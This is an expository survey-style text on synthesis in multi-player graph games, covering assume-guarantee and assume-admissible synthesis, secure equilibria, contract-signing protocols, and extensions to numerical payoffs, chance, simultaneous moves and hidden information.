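In a synthesis problem, the designer chooses the players' strategies instead of predicting them. Given an arena and a specification for each component, she must construct programs that meet all the specifications when they run together, so that every player wins the resulting play. Each program should also meet its specification when the others behave differently, because somebody may later replace a component or one may contain a mistake. Synthesis methods differ mainly in which other behaviors they consider.

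### Too much hostility and too much trust

*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) uses mutual exclusion to illustrate the problem. Two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and the part of a program that uses it is called the critical section. A scheduler decides which process runs next, and it must be fair, meaning that each process runs infinitely often. A process meets its specification if the two are never in their critical sections at the same time and it eventually enters its own after each request to do so.

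The designer supplies an outline of both programs. To ask for entry, a process raises its flag and sets a shared variable, turn, to the other process's number. It then waits as long as some condition holds, enters, leaves and lowers its flag. After that it may ask again or stay idle forever. The outline does not specify the waiting condition, for which each process has eight candidates.

Chatterjee and Henzinger call the cooperative version weak co-synthesis. It only requires programs that work with each other. For example, process 1 could wait while turn is 2, process 2 could wait while turn is 1, and both could keep asking forever. They would then take turns and both meet their specifications. But if somebody changed process 2 to ask only once, process 1 would eventually wait forever.

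In classical co-synthesis, each process has to meet its specification whatever the other does within the outline. That is impossible here because process 2 could choose a condition that lets it enter while process 1 is inside. Process 1 can prevent this only by never entering, which also violates its specification.

However, process 2 would also violate its own specification if it entered at that moment. Secure equilibrium assumes a hostile opponent whose first priority is its own specification, so process 2 wouldn't do this.

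### Assume-guarantee synthesis

It isn't enough to require that process 1 meets its specification whenever process 2 does. Process 1 could satisfy this requirement by making process 2 fail. In the two-step game, for example, player 1 satisfies it by moving to s2, where both lose. Chatterjee and Henzinger therefore combine it with a joint requirement. Let φ1 and φ2 be the specifications. The two finished programs have to satisfy three conditions under every fair scheduler:

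- If the finished process 1 runs with any version of process 2 that the outline allows, then φ1 holds whenever φ2 does.
- If the finished process 2 runs with any version of process 1 that the outline allows, then φ2 holds whenever φ1 does.
- If the two finished processes run together, both φ1 and φ2 hold.

In the mutual exclusion example, only one of the eight waiting conditions works for process 1: it waits while process 2's flag is up and turn is 2. If it waited merely while turn is 2, process 2 could enter once and then stay idle, which would meet φ2 and leave process 1 waiting. Under the right condition, process 1 can wait forever only if process 2 keeps its flag up without ever entering, and then φ2 fails as well. With the mirror-image condition for process 2, the result is Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution to the problem. (The program listing in the paper has the two values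 of turn the wrong way round, which would let both processes in at once. The accompanying case analysis names the right conditions.)

Chatterjee and Henzinger turn the outline into a game with three players to find such programs automatically. Each vertex records the values of all the variables and who moves next. The scheduler picks a process, which then updates its variables. Without the scheduler, the first two conditions would require both strategies to be retaliating, and the third would require both players to win, so the solutions would be exactly the secure equilibria in which both win.

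The scheduler complicates this, because an assume-guarantee solution has to withstand a process and the scheduler acting together, while a secure equilibrium only has to withstand one deviating player. Suppose process 1 can either share a resource or start a race for it. In a race, whichever process runs next gets the resource and the other fails. In one secure equilibrium, process 1 shares and both succeed, because the scheduler would let process 2 win any race. But no assume-guarantee solution exists, since another fair scheduler might let process 1 win.

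Chatterjee and Henzinger's procedure wrongly accepts this example. It searches for joint attacks by a process and the scheduler only among vertices from which the process can succeed whatever the scheduler does, and the race isn't one of them. For prefix-independent specifications, we can repair the procedure by searching the whole arena for attacks. The two processes must then be able to meet both specifications, under every fair scheduler, without visiting a vertex from which an attack is possible. The mutual exclusion result doesn't depend on the procedure, because the case analysis checks the conditions directly.

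The arena has a vertex for every combination of variable values, so it can be very large. Chatterjee and Henzinger therefore also give rules for working with simplified arenas that merge many vertices into one. They simplify the arena separately for each process, because different details matter to each specification.

### Signing a contract over a network

In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, Chatterjee and Raman (2010) applied the method to three players. An originator and a recipient want to exchange signatures on a contract, and a trusted third party can step in if something goes wrong. Normally, the originator proposes the contract, the recipient agrees, the originator sends her signature, and the recipient then sends his. Messages between the two may get lost, but messages to and from the third party always arrive eventually.

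Either agent can ask the third party to resolve the exchange by issuing valid replacements for missing signatures. The originator can also ask it to abort the exchange by issuing abort tokens. Each agent's objective is to get the other's signature, or else to get an abort token while the other gets no signature. The third party's objective is to treat both agents alike and never issue both signatures and abort tokens for the same contract.

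Classical co-synthesis fails because the originator and the third party could together deny the recipient a signature. Weak co-synthesis accepts unsafe protocols, including one in which both agents exchange their intentions and then separately ask the third party for signatures. If the recipient instead asks as soon as he gets the proposal, he receives the originator's signature, but she cannot get his because the third party needs his message of agreement, which he never sent.

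Assume-guarantee synthesis also has no solution without a third party, for the same reason that Alice and Bob could not swap items safely on their own.

With a third party, Chatterjee and Raman determine exactly what the solutions have in common. The third party must send its first decision to both agents and never contradict it later. The originator must not ask to abort before she has proposed anything or after she has sent her signature, and she must not send her signature after asking to abort. Neither she nor the third party may stay idle indefinitely. The recipient can do anything the outline allows. These rules separate three published protocols:

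| Protocol | How the third party answers | Assume-guarantee solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer–Markowitch | sends one decision to both agents and keeps to it | yes |
| Asokan–Shoup–Waidner | answers only the agent who asked, and may abort after resolving | no, because each agent can cheat the other |
| Garay–Jakobsson–MacKenzie | answers only the agent who asked, but consistently | no, although it is fair to both agents |

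The third protocol fails only because Chatterjee and Raman give the third party a strict objective. They derive a new protocol in which the recipient can also ask to abort, which none of the three allows. Their method takes time quadratic in the size of the model. It treats each message as a unit, so it finds safe orders of messages, but the cryptography requires other methods.

They prove that every solution is free of attacks, meaning that no group of participants can meet its own objectives while making somebody outside the group fail. This doesn't follow from the assume-guarantee conditions alone. Suppose player 1 chooses between the payoffs (1,1,1) and (1,0,0), and the other players never move. Choosing (1,1,1) satisfies all the conditions, because players 2 and 3 only lose together, so neither loses while everybody else wins. But player 1 can still attack both of them by choosing (1,0,0),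 where she also wins. In contract signing, the rules for the third party prevent this kind of attack by ensuring that neither agent can make the third party fail.

A stronger condition would work in general, namely that each player wins whenever at least one other player does. Together with the requirement that everybody wins, this condition defines the doomsday equilibria described earlier.

As with Alice and Bob's exchange, a protocol in which nobody signs anything can be free of attacks, so Chatterjee and Raman also require that a successful exchange be possible.

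### Obligations instead of threats

An assume-guarantee solution is a specific pair of programs, including the threats each makes against the other. Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, note that synthesis tools tend to produce programs that punish a deviation immediately, so a single mistake can make every program fail. They also note that threats are unnecessary if the designer writes every component. She can instead give each component a new specification that includes its obligations to the others.

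Their method therefore looks for a list of new specifications, one for each player, with three properties:

- A play satisfies all the new specifications exactly when it satisfies all the original ones, so no good play is lost.
- Each player can enforce her new specification on her own, whatever the others do.
- If every player uses a strategy that enforces her new specification, the result is a secure equilibrium in which everybody wins.

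Nayak and Schmuck call such a list a most general winning secure equilibrium. Different teams can then write the components separately, and any program that enforces its new specification will work with the others.

Their first example uses the graph of the cyclic game described earlier but exchanges the players' objectives. Player 1 now wants the token to visit c infinitely often, and player 2 wants it to visit a infinitely often. Player 2 can move from a to the sink x, and player 1 can move from b to x. Each player's obligation is never to move to x. Her new specification is to keep this obligation and, if the other player keeps hers, to achieve her objective. Player 1 can do this by always moving from b to c, and player 2 by always moving from d to a.

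The general algorithm finds the obligations in rounds:

1. Start with no obligations.
2. Give each player the specification "keep your own obligations, and meet your original objective if the others keep theirs". If every player can enforce hers from the starting vertex, return these specifications.
3. Otherwise, work out for each player which behavior of her own would make her objective unattainable even with help, assuming that the others keep their current obligations. Add avoiding it to her obligations.
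4. If no obligation has changed, give up. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The player must always be able to keep the obligations found in step 3, and keeping them must let the other players help her win. The obligations must also not exclude any play on which she wins while the others keep theirs.

In another of their examples, player 2 owns a vertex h, where she can keep the token or send it to p or q. Player 1 owns p and q. From p, she can move the token to a goal where both players win, return it to h, or make a move after which she can no longer win. From q, she can return the token to h or move it to a sink where only player 2 wins.

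The first round obliges player 1 never to ruin her own chances and to eventually stop returning the token from p. It obliges player 2 to eventually stop keeping the token at h. Player 1 still can't be sure of winning, because player 2 might send the token to q every time. But player 2 could gain from this only if player 1 moved to the sink where only player 2 wins, and player 1's obligations now exclude that move. The second round therefore obliges player 2 to eventually stop sending the token to q. The token then has to go to p and on to the goal, and both players can enforce their new specifications.

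Any answer the algorithm returns is correct, but the algorithm may run forever. An obligation can be a complicated condition that requires a larger arena, and the arena can grow in every round. Nayak and Schmuck give a second version, in which a player can only be obliged never to use a certain edge or to use it only finitely often. Since there are finitely many edges, this version always stops. For parity objectives with d priorities and k players, it takes time O(k²|E|·(2|V| + 2|E|)^(d+2)), where |V| and |E| are the numbers of vertices and edges. It may miss a solution that the first version would find. Nayak and Schmuck report that it can handle the mutual exclusion protocol, but give no running times.

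In step 3, both versions derive each player's obligations from her own objective, so they can't oblige her to use a threat that ruins her own chances. In the cyclic game with its original objectives, the first round forbids player 2 from moving to x, even though only the threat of that move stops player 1 from winning alone. The algorithm therefore stops without a solution, although a secure equilibrium exists in which both players win.

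The stopping game shows that this can happen even when suitable specifications exist. We can require player 1 to bring the token to t1, and player 2 to ensure that the token eventually reaches a sink. Player 1 then has to stop at once, and player 2 has to plan to stop at some point. Every such pair of strategies is a secure equilibrium in which both win. The algorithm does not find this solution because it begins by forbidding player 2 to stop.

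### Assume-admissible synthesis

We can also avoid threats by changing what each player assumes about the others. In assume-admissible synthesis, which Nayak and Schmuck credit to Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, each player assumes only that nobody uses a dominated strategy. Her own strategy has to satisfy two conditions:

- It is admissible.
- It wins against every combination of admissible strategies of the other players.

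If every player's strategy satisfies both conditions, all players win. The first condition ensures that each player faces only admissible strategies, and the second ensures that she wins against them.

Both conditions apply to each player's strategy separately, so combining player 1's strategy from one solution with player 2's from another gives another solution. A team can therefore replace its component with any other that satisfies the conditions, without telling the other teams.

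Assume-guarantee solutions do not have this property. In one solution of the stopping game, player 1 stops on her second visit to v1 and player 2 plans to stop on her second visit to v2. In another, both stop on the first visit. If player 1 uses her strategy from the first solution and player 2 uses hers from the second, player 2 stops before player 1 does, and both lose.

The requirement that a player's own strategy be admissible is necessary. Suppose player 1 can end the game with a win for both players or pass the token to player 2, who can make both win or both lose. Passing wins against player 2's only admissible strategy, which is to make both win. Player 2's plan to make both lose wins against player 1's only admissible strategy, which is to end the game at once. Each plan satisfies the second condition, but both players lose if they follow these plans together.

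A small scheduling system shows how much freedom the method can leave. In each round, a user may ask for either of two tasks. A controller must pass each request to a scheduler within a fixed number of steps, and may not repeat a request until the scheduler has granted it. The scheduler must never grant both tasks at once. It must grant task 1 in the same round as the request or the next round, and task 2 in exactly the next round.

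Neither component can succeed alone, because the controller fails if the scheduler never grants anything, and the scheduler fails if the controller keeps requesting both tasks. In one assume-guarantee solution, the components follow a fixed timetable. The controller requests each task in turn, whatever the user wants, and the scheduler grants it a round later. If either component departs from the timetable, the other stops cooperating and both fail.

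An admissible controller never repeats a pending request, and it passes on new requests in time if the scheduler's grants allow it. An admissible scheduler grants task 1 first if it receives both requests in the same round, and otherwise grants the older request first. Each round takes three steps. If the controller has at least four steps to pass on a request, every combination of admissible strategies meets both specifications. The components then respond to the user, and a small change in one doesn't make the other stop responding.

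### The algorithm and its cost

For prefix-independent objectives, we can find out whether an assume-admissible solution exists by solving one zero-sum game for each player:

1. Compute every player's value at every vertex, as defined earlier.
2. For a given player i, delete every edge with which another player would lower her own value.
3. In the remaining arena, decide whether player i can win every play that admissible strategies of the others could produce.

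Step 3 uses the conditions given earlier for the outcomes of admissible strategies. A solution exists exactly when the answer is yes for every player. The strategy found in step 3 may be dominated, but by Berwanger's theorem some admissible strategy dominates it. That strategy wins whenever the original one does, so it satisfies both conditions.

If the objectives are Büchi, all this takes polynomial time. Once we have deleted the edges in step 2, each other player's strategy is consistent with admissibility as long as the play infinitely often visits one of her targets, one of her "Help!"-states, or a vertex where her value is −1. These vertices form one set for each other player. Player i must therefore ensure that if the play visits every such set infinitely often, it also visits player i's own targets infinitely often. A counter like the one used earlier for secure equilibria turns this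 into a parity objective with three priorities.

For Muller objectives, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as solving a zero-sum Muller game, because every strategy of a player who always wins is admissible, so the other player has to win against all of them. A designer can use a player who always wins to represent a user or an environment about which she wants to assume nothing.

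### What happens in the running examples?

| Game | Can both win together? | Can each force a win alone? | Assume-guarantee solution? | Assume-admissible solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | yes | no | no | no |
| Stopping game, from v1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cyclic game, from a | yes | no | yes | no |

In the two-step game, player 1 cannot deter player 2 from choosing s3 or rule out that choice as irrational, so both methods fail. The designer has to change the game, for example by making player 2's specification depend on her choice.

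In the stopping game, both methods lead to payoffs (1,1), but player 2 needs a different strategy for each. In an assume-guarantee solution she has to plan to stop at some point, while in an assume-admissible solution she has to plan always to return the token.

The better choice for player 2 depends on what might go wrong. The admissible strategy tolerates mistakes better, but if somebody replaces player 1's program with one that never stops, the strategy lets the new program succeed to player 2's detriment.

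In the cyclic game, assume-guarantee synthesis succeeds by using the threat of moving to x. Assume-admissible synthesis fails because this threat is dominated.

With two players and Borel objectives, an assume-guarantee solution exists whenever an assume-admissible solution does. Suppose that, at some point on the play produced by an assume-admissible solution, player 1 had a strongly winning strategy. She could follow her original strategy up to that point and then switch. By Faella's conditions, the combined strategy would still be admissible. But player 2 would lose against it, which contradicts the assumption that her strategy wins against every admissible strategy of player 1. The same argument holds with the players exchanged, so both have retaliating strategies throughout the play. If both follow the play and switch to these strategies when the other deviates, they have a secure equilibrium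 in which both win.

Nayak and Schmuck's method is incomparable with assume-admissible synthesis. It fails on the stopping game, where assume-admissible synthesis succeeds, but it succeeds on their example with h, p and q, where assume-admissible synthesis fails. In that example, player 2 can admissibly send the token to q forever, because player 1 might move to the sink where only player 2 wins. Player 1's only admissible strategy returns the token every time, so both lose.

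A second round of elimination would solve this example. Once player 2 knows that player 1 will never move to that sink, eventually sending the token to p dominates sending it to q forever. Assume-admissible synthesis uses only one round, so it can miss solutions that depend on what a player expects the others to have ruled out.

### Rational and best-effort synthesis

The methods so far treat all components alike. In rational synthesis, which Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced, the designer writes only one component, the system, and the others pursue their own objectives. In the cooperative version, she also suggests strategies to the others. Their strategies must form an equilibrium once the system's strategy is fixed, and the system must win. In the non-cooperative version, the system must win whichever equilibrium the others choose.

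For Nash equilibria, the cooperative problem amounts to deciding whether the whole game has a Nash equilibrium in which the system wins, since a winning system has no reason to deviate. This is a case of the constrained existence problem, which takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives. A solution may not exist, because the system's objective may be impossible to achieve. For specifications in linear temporal logic, the cooperative problem is complete for doubly exponential time, as is ordinary synthesis against a hostile environment.

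In the two-step game, if player 1 is the system, she can solve the cooperative version by moving to s1 and suggesting that player 2 choose s4. The non-cooperative version has no solution, because s3 is just as good for player 2.

If player 2 is the system in the stopping game, she can solve the non-cooperative version by always stopping at v2. Player 1's only best response is to stop at once, so both win. If player 2 always returned the token, player 1 could also respond by continuing forever. Here the system commits to its threat before the others choose, so it doesn't matter that the threat is dominated.

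Any strategy from a two-player assume-guarantee solution also solves the non-cooperative version for the player who uses it. The opponent can win against this strategy, so each of her best responses wins. The strategy is also retaliating, which means that the player using it wins whenever the opponent does. Brice studies rational verification, the related problem of checking whether a given strategy enforces a property against every rational response.

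When none of these methods finds a solution, a designer can still use best-effort synthesis, which Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin developed and which looks for an admissible strategy for a single agent. The designer can state an assumption about the environment, and dominance is then judged only against environment strategies that guarantee it. A best-effort strategy exists whenever the environment can guarantee the assumption. For specifications in linear temporal logic, finding one is again complete for doubly exponential time, so in the worst case it is no harder than looking for a strategy that is certain to win.

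Although a best-effort program is guaranteed to exist, it may fail even if every other program is also best-effort, as player 1's does in the two-step game if player 2 chooses s3.

A more demanding approach is to look for a dominant strategy, which wins whenever any other strategy would have won. Basset and colleagues note that Damm and Finkbeiner use this condition to synthesise distributed systems, and that every dominant strategy is admissible. But a dominant strategy may not exist. For example, neither choice is dominant in the earlier game where player 1 chooses a or b and player 2 then decides whether player 1 wins.

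## Do the results survive numerical payoffs, chance, simultaneous moves and hidden information?

In the games so far, players mostly just win or lose, move in turn, see everything that happens, and face no random events. Real components, however, can be slow or wasteful as well as right or wrong, and they may run in parallel, fail at random or keep part of their state private. Secure equilibria still exist for many kinds of numerical payoff, but they can fail to exist when two players move at the same time. Admissible strategies still exist when players move simultaneously, but some games with numerical payoffs or hidden information have none.

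### Secure equilibria in weighted games

Bruyère and colleagues give every edge two numbers, one reward for each player. A player's payoff can be the smallest or largest reward she receives along the play, the smallest or largest she receives infinitely often, the long-run average of her rewards, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. With two players, a secure equilibrium exists for each of these measures. The table gives their results for an arena with n vertices and m edges. Its last column covers deciding whether some secure equilibrium has payoffs within given bounds.

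| Payoff | Memory states that suffice | Time to construct one | Payoffs within given bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest or largest reward | nm² + 3 | polynomial | in P |
| Smallest or largest recurring reward | n + 2 | polynomial | in P |
| Long-run average | n + 2 | pseudo-polynomial | in NP and in co-NP |
| Discounted sum | n + 2 | pseudo-polynomial | unknown |

"Pseudo-polynomial" means polynomial in the numerical value of the rewards rather than in the number of digits needed to write them. For discounted sums, Bruyère and colleagues link the last problem to another that was already open.

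The proof uses two zero-sum games. In one, player 1 tries to get a pair of payoffs that she ranks as high as possible, and player 2 tries to prevent this. In the other, the roles are swapped. Both games are determined, so each player has a best pair that she can guarantee, and her opponent can prevent anything better. The usual punishment argument then works, except that the opponent punishes a player who deviates by holding her to this pair instead of making her lose.

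In two-player Boolean games, where each player either wins or loses, one secure payoff profile is always at least as good for both players as any other. This can fail with three payoff values. Suppose player 1 can end the game with payoffs (1,2) or pass the token to player 2, who ends it with (2,1) or (0,0). In one secure equilibrium, player 1 passes and player 2 chooses (2,1). In another, player 1 ends the game at once because player 2 would respond to a pass with (0,0). Player 1 prefers the first equilibrium and player 2 prefers the second, which relies on a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out.

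### Reaching a target as soon as possible

*On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* (Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril, 2012) studies games in which each player wants the token to reach her target in as few steps as possible, and never reaching it counts as infinitely many steps. It proves that every such game with two players has a finite-memory secure equilibrium. It also proves that any secure equilibrium can be replaced by a finite-memory one in which the same players reach their targets.

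This doesn't follow from the Boolean theorem, because speed can matter more to a player than hurting her opponent. Suppose only player 1 moves, and she has two paths. One reaches her target in one step and later reaches player 2's target. The other reaches her target in two steps and never reaches player 2's. She takes the second path if only arrival counts, because it makes player 2 lose, but she takes the first if speed counts.

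In another of their examples, player 1 moves the token from A to B or to D, which is player 2's target. From D it returns to A. At B, player 2 moves it to C, which is player 1's target, or back to A. Both players reach their targets in a Nash equilibrium where player 1 visits D first and player 2 moves the token to C only after that. Player 1's cost is 4 and player 2's is 1. But player 2's cost is fixed once the token has visited D, so player 2 could then keep returning the token to A at no loss, and the profile is not secure. No secure equilibrium lets both players reach their targets. In one secure equilibrium, player 1 always moves to B, player 2 always returns the token to A, and neither player reaches their target.

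For three or more players, Brihaye and colleagues gave only an exponential-space algorithm for deciding whether a secure equilibrium exists. De Pril and colleagues then proved that one always does, and used the earlier paper's results to obtain an exponential-space algorithm for finding one. In the equilibrium it finds, every player who reaches her target does so within 2kn steps, where k is the number of players and n the number of vertices.

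### The theorem for continuous payoffs

The proof applies to all continuous payoffs. A payoff is continuous if any two plays that agree for long enough give nearly the same value. Discounted sums are continuous because late rewards add very little. A payoff that rewards early arrival is also continuous if it gives a player 1/(t + 1) for reaching the target after t steps and 0 for never reaching it. Boolean reachability is not continuous, because two plays can agree for a million steps before one reaches the target and wins while the other never does.

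De Pril and colleagues prove that a secure equilibrium exists for any number of players if the payoffs are bounded and continuous and each vertex offers finitely many moves. The game may have countably many vertices and may include chance moves. The construction has five steps:

1. For each player and each history, find her guarantee, which is the highest expected payoff she can secure against all the others together.
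2. At every history, delete the moves that would lower the guarantee of the player who has to move.
3. Recompute the guarantees in the smaller game and delete again. Repeat this, for ever if necessary, and keep the moves that survive every round.
4. Among all strategy profiles that use only surviving moves, choose one with the smallest total payoff.
5. Let the players follow this profile. If one of them leaves it, the others hold her to her guarantee in the smaller game. If she ever uses a deleted move, they hold her to her guarantee in the original game instead.

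Deleting moves never lowers a player's guarantee, because she keeps her own best moves while the others lose options. In the final game, her own moves leave her guarantee unchanged on average, and nobody else's moves can reduce it. So after any number of steps, she can still expect at least her original guarantee. By continuity, every profile of surviving moves gives every player at least her guarantee over the whole play.

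A player who uses a deleted move gets strictly less than she would have, and one who switches to other surviving moves gets no more than before. So the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If a deviation leaves the deviator's payoff unchanged, it must use only surviving moves, and so must the punishment that follows. The result is one of the profiles compared in step 4, so its total payoff can't be below the minimum, and the other players' combined payoff doesn't fall. This makes the profile sum-secure, and therefore secure.

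In the two-step game, steps 1 to 3 delete nothing, because player 1's guarantee at s0 is 0 whichever way she moves and player 2 wins at s1 either way. The total payoff is 0 at s2, 1 at s3 and 2 at s4, so step 4 has player 1 move to s2. If she moves to s1 instead, player 2 punishes her by moving to s3. These strategies form the secure equilibrium found earlier. A designer would rarely use this method to choose among several equilibria, since it looks for the smallest total.

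### What chance changes

The other existence theorem of De Pril and colleagues, for payoffs with finitely many values, does not allow chance moves. Its proof subtracts from each player's payoff a penalty for the other players' success, which is too small to outweigh any gain in the player's own payoff. With chance moves, a player with a Boolean objective maximises her probability of winning, which might rise by an arbitrarily small amount, so no fixed penalty is small enough. Neither theorem therefore guarantees a secure equilibrium in a game with chance moves and, for example, Büchi objectives.

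The result about speed also requires games without chance. The payoff 1/(t + 1) orders arrival times correctly when they are known for sure, but may misorder them when they are random. Suppose a player can either arrive after exactly 3 steps or take an equal chance of 1 step and 7 steps. The first option is faster on average, 3 steps against 4, but its payoff is only 0.25, while the gamble's expected payoff is 0.3125.

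Even without chance moves, neither theorem covers long-run average payoffs for three or more players, because these averages can take infinitely many values and are not continuous. The theorems do cover the smallest and largest rewards, whether taken over the whole play or only over rewards that recur infinitely often, since these take finitely many values on a finite graph. They also cover discounted sums, which are continuous.

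### Numerical payoffs can leave no admissible strategy

Suppose player 1 can collect as many coins as she likes, one at a time, but gets nothing unless she eventually leaves. Leaving with k + 1 coins is better than leaving with k, so every strategy is dominated and none is admissible. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games*, by Brenguier and colleagues, uses a game of this kind and a version in which player 2 decides each time whether player 1 gets the coin. Admissible strategies can also fail to exist when payoffs are bounded, as in the earlier game where a player receives 1 − 1/n for stopping on day n.

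In both games, the player has no admissible strategy because no strategy achieves the best payoff she can approach. Brenguier and colleagues prove that every player has an admissible strategy if, after every history, some strategy achieves the highest payoff she can guarantee and some strategy achieves the highest payoff she could get with the other players' help. This condition holds when the payoff is the smallest or largest reward seen during the play, the smallest or largest reward seen infinitely often, or the long-run average reward. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) shows that an admissible strategy also always exists in a class of games where a player wants to reach a goal at the lowest cost.

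Admissible strategies are harder to recognise with numerical payoffs, because whether a choice is admissible may depend on what the player gave up earlier. In a simplified version of an example from Brenguier and colleagues, player 1 can take a payoff of 5 or move on. If she moves on, she can take 3 or let player 2 choose whether she gets 2 or 9. If the game started at this second choice, both options would be admissible. But turning down 5 and then taking 3 is dominated by taking 5, so if she moves on, an admissible strategy must let player 2 choose. With Boolean payoffs, a player's earlier admissible moves never restrict her in this way.

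Faella's two conditions therefore need a new form. Provided a player can always achieve her guarantee, a strategy is admissible exactly when one of these holds at every history where she has to move:

- With help, the strategy can still earn more than she could have guaranteed at that point.
- The strategy earns exactly her guarantee whatever the others do, and no strategy that keeps this guarantee could ever earn more.

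Taking 3 fails both conditions at the first vertex, where the player can guarantee herself 5. With payoffs of 0 and 1, the first condition applies when the player needs help to win, and the second applies when she can force a win or can no longer win.

The ideas behind assume-admissible synthesis also carry over to numerical payoffs. In one game with long-run average payoffs, player 1 can guarantee only 1, because player 2 might keep returning the token to player 1. But player 2 can guarantee herself 2 by keeping the token on another cycle, and she risks getting 0 if she returns it. Returning it is therefore dominated, so player 1 can guarantee 2 against every admissible strategy.

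### Can a whole chain of strategies be rational?

Berwanger's other result, that every dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one, fails even in some games where admissible strategies exist. The earlier asking game is an example, with payoffs of 2 for a granted request, 1 for quitting and 0 for asking forever without success. Asking forever is player 1's only admissible strategy, but it doesn't dominate quitting, because it can yield 0 when quitting guarantees 1. A cautious player would rather ask many times and then quit.

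A coin toss creates the same problem in a win-lose game. If quitting gives player 1 a 1/2 chance of winning, her probabilities of winning are 1, 1/2 and 0, in the same order as the three payoffs. So Berwanger's result fails with chance moves if players compare probabilities of winning. It holds in this example if they count only winning with probability 1, because quitting is then as bad as losing.

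In *Beyond admissibility*, Basset and colleagues respond by treating an increasing chain of strategies as a single object. One chain is at least as good as another if every strategy in the second is matched or dominated by some strategy in the first. In the asking game, the strategies "ask k times, then quit" for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on form a maximal chain, meaning that no chain is strictly better. This chain represents the cautious behavior that admissibility rejects.

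After a small change to the game, some chains lie below no maximal one. Suppose player 2 can first go round a loop any number of times. Player 1 can then make the number of her requests a function of the number of loops. Such functions can grow faster and faster without limit, and Basset and colleagues use this to build uncountably long sequences of ever better chains with no maximal chain above them.

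Programs can't use most of these functions. If we allow only a countable set of strategies, such as those a computer can carry out, every chain is maximal or lies below a maximal one. For games where each sink has a whole-number payoff and endless play gives 0, Basset and colleagues represent chains with "parameterised automata", which are finite machines that can also repeat an action some large but finite number of times. Every finite-memory strategy lies below a maximal chain or strategy of this kind, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether one such chain dominates another. The designer still has to choose the number of repetitions, and dominance doesn't determine where to stop.

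### Simultaneous moves can rule out secure equilibria

Chatterjee and colleagues noted that a secure equilibrium need not exist when players choose at the same time. One move each and Boolean payoffs are enough to show it:

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses T | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| Player 1 chooses B | (0,1) | (0,0) |

- T and L is a Nash equilibrium because both players win. It is not secure, because player 2 can switch to R, which makes player 1 lose while player 2 still wins.
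- T and R is a Nash equilibrium because player 2 wins and player 1 would also lose with B. It is not secure, because switching to B would make player 2 lose too.
- B and R is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 would win with L.
- B and L is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would win with T.

In each of the four cells, one of the players prefers to switch, so none is a secure equilibrium. The two-player existence proof fails at its first step, which assumes that either player 2 can force the payoffs (0,1) or player 1 can prevent them. Here those payoffs occur in two diagonally opposite cells, so the players are in effect playing matching pennies, and neither has a choice that guarantees success. If either player moved first and the other saw the move, a secure equilibrium would exist.

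The game still has no equilibrium when players can randomise, if each player first maximises her own probability of winning and then minimises the other's. If player 2 chooses L with any positive probability, player 1's only best response is T. Player 2 then wins whatever she does, so she prefers to always choose R, which makes player 1 lose. Against R, player 1 loses whatever she does, so she prefers B, which makes player 2 lose as well. But against B, player 2 does better with L.

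The earlier recoding, with payoffs 2v1 − v2 and 2v2 − v1, does have an equilibrium in randomised strategies, in which player 1 chooses B a third of the time although she never wins by choosing B. That equilibrium is not even a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the recoding no longer represents a player who puts her own objective first.

### Admissible strategies with simultaneous moves

In this table, T dominates B and L dominates R, so (T, L) is the only admissible profile, and both players win in it. For longer games with simultaneous moves, Basset and colleagues prove in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* that every player has an admissible strategy, and that every strategy is admissible or dominated by an admissible one. Players may randomise, and both results hold whether winning means winning for certain or winning with probability 1.

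Which of two strategies dominates the other can depend on whether a player must win with probability 1 or for certain. In the main example, both players have to cooperate to move the token from s0 to s1 and then to s2, which is player 2's target. At s2, each player picks one of two sides. If the sides match, the token moves to player 1's target. Otherwise, they pick again. If winning with probability 1 is enough, player 1 should toss a coin every time, because the sides will almost surely match eventually. Always picking the same side is then dominated, since player 2 might always pick the other. If player 1 has to win for certain, tossing a coin never succeeds, because an endless run of mismatches is still possible. Always picking the same side then dominates tossing a coin, because it wins if player 2 picks that side too.

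Faella's conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. Suppose winning with probability 1 is enough, and player 1 refuses to cooperate on the first visit to s1 but cooperates later. She can still win with help, so her strategy meets both conditions. But player 2 might have been willing to cooperate only on that first visit, so her strategy is dominated. When players take turns, waiting can be worthwhile because the others may reward it. In this game, if player 2 refuses, the token stays at s1 whatever player 1 does, so player 2 can't reward her for refusing.

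Basset and colleagues therefore add a condition on single moves. One move is at least as good as another if, for every choice by the other players, it leads to a value at least as high. If both values are 0, both moves must also lead to the same vertex. An admissible strategy must meet Faella's conditions and never use a move that is worse than another in this sense. For safety objectives, the condition on moves is enough on its own, much as the local test is in turn-based games.

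Assume-admissible synthesis also remains possible for omega-regular objectives. The algorithm has to record which moves the players chose, because the token's path may not reveal who refused to help. The players do not see this record, so the algorithm has to solve a game with hidden information.

### Hidden information

Two simultaneous choices are equivalent to two choices made in turn, where the second player doesn't see the first player's choice. The table above therefore also describes a game with hidden information, so a secure equilibrium need not exist in such games either.

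Admissible strategies can now fail to exist too, even with Boolean payoffs. Suppose player 2 may put a prize in a closed box at any time, or never. Player 1 can't see inside and may open the box only once. She wins if the prize is there. Opening it one step later is always at least as good, and better if player 2 puts the prize in during that step. If she never opens the box, she always loses. As in the game with the coins, every strategy is dominated. If player 1 could see the prize, she would wait for it and then open the box.

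In *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information*, Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues (2017) use a reachability game based on this idea to show that Berwanger's results fail. They study two players who do not randomise, and find that only safety objectives guarantee player 1 an admissible strategy whatever information is hidden.

Safety works because every chain of ever better strategies has a limit that is at least as good as all of them. Suppose the limit lost against some behavior of player 2 that an earlier strategy in the chain beats. It would lose after finitely many steps. Later strategies agree with the limit for that long, so they would lose too, which contradicts their being better than the earlier one. In the box game, the limit strategy never opens the box and loses, but no finite part of the play is enough to establish the loss.

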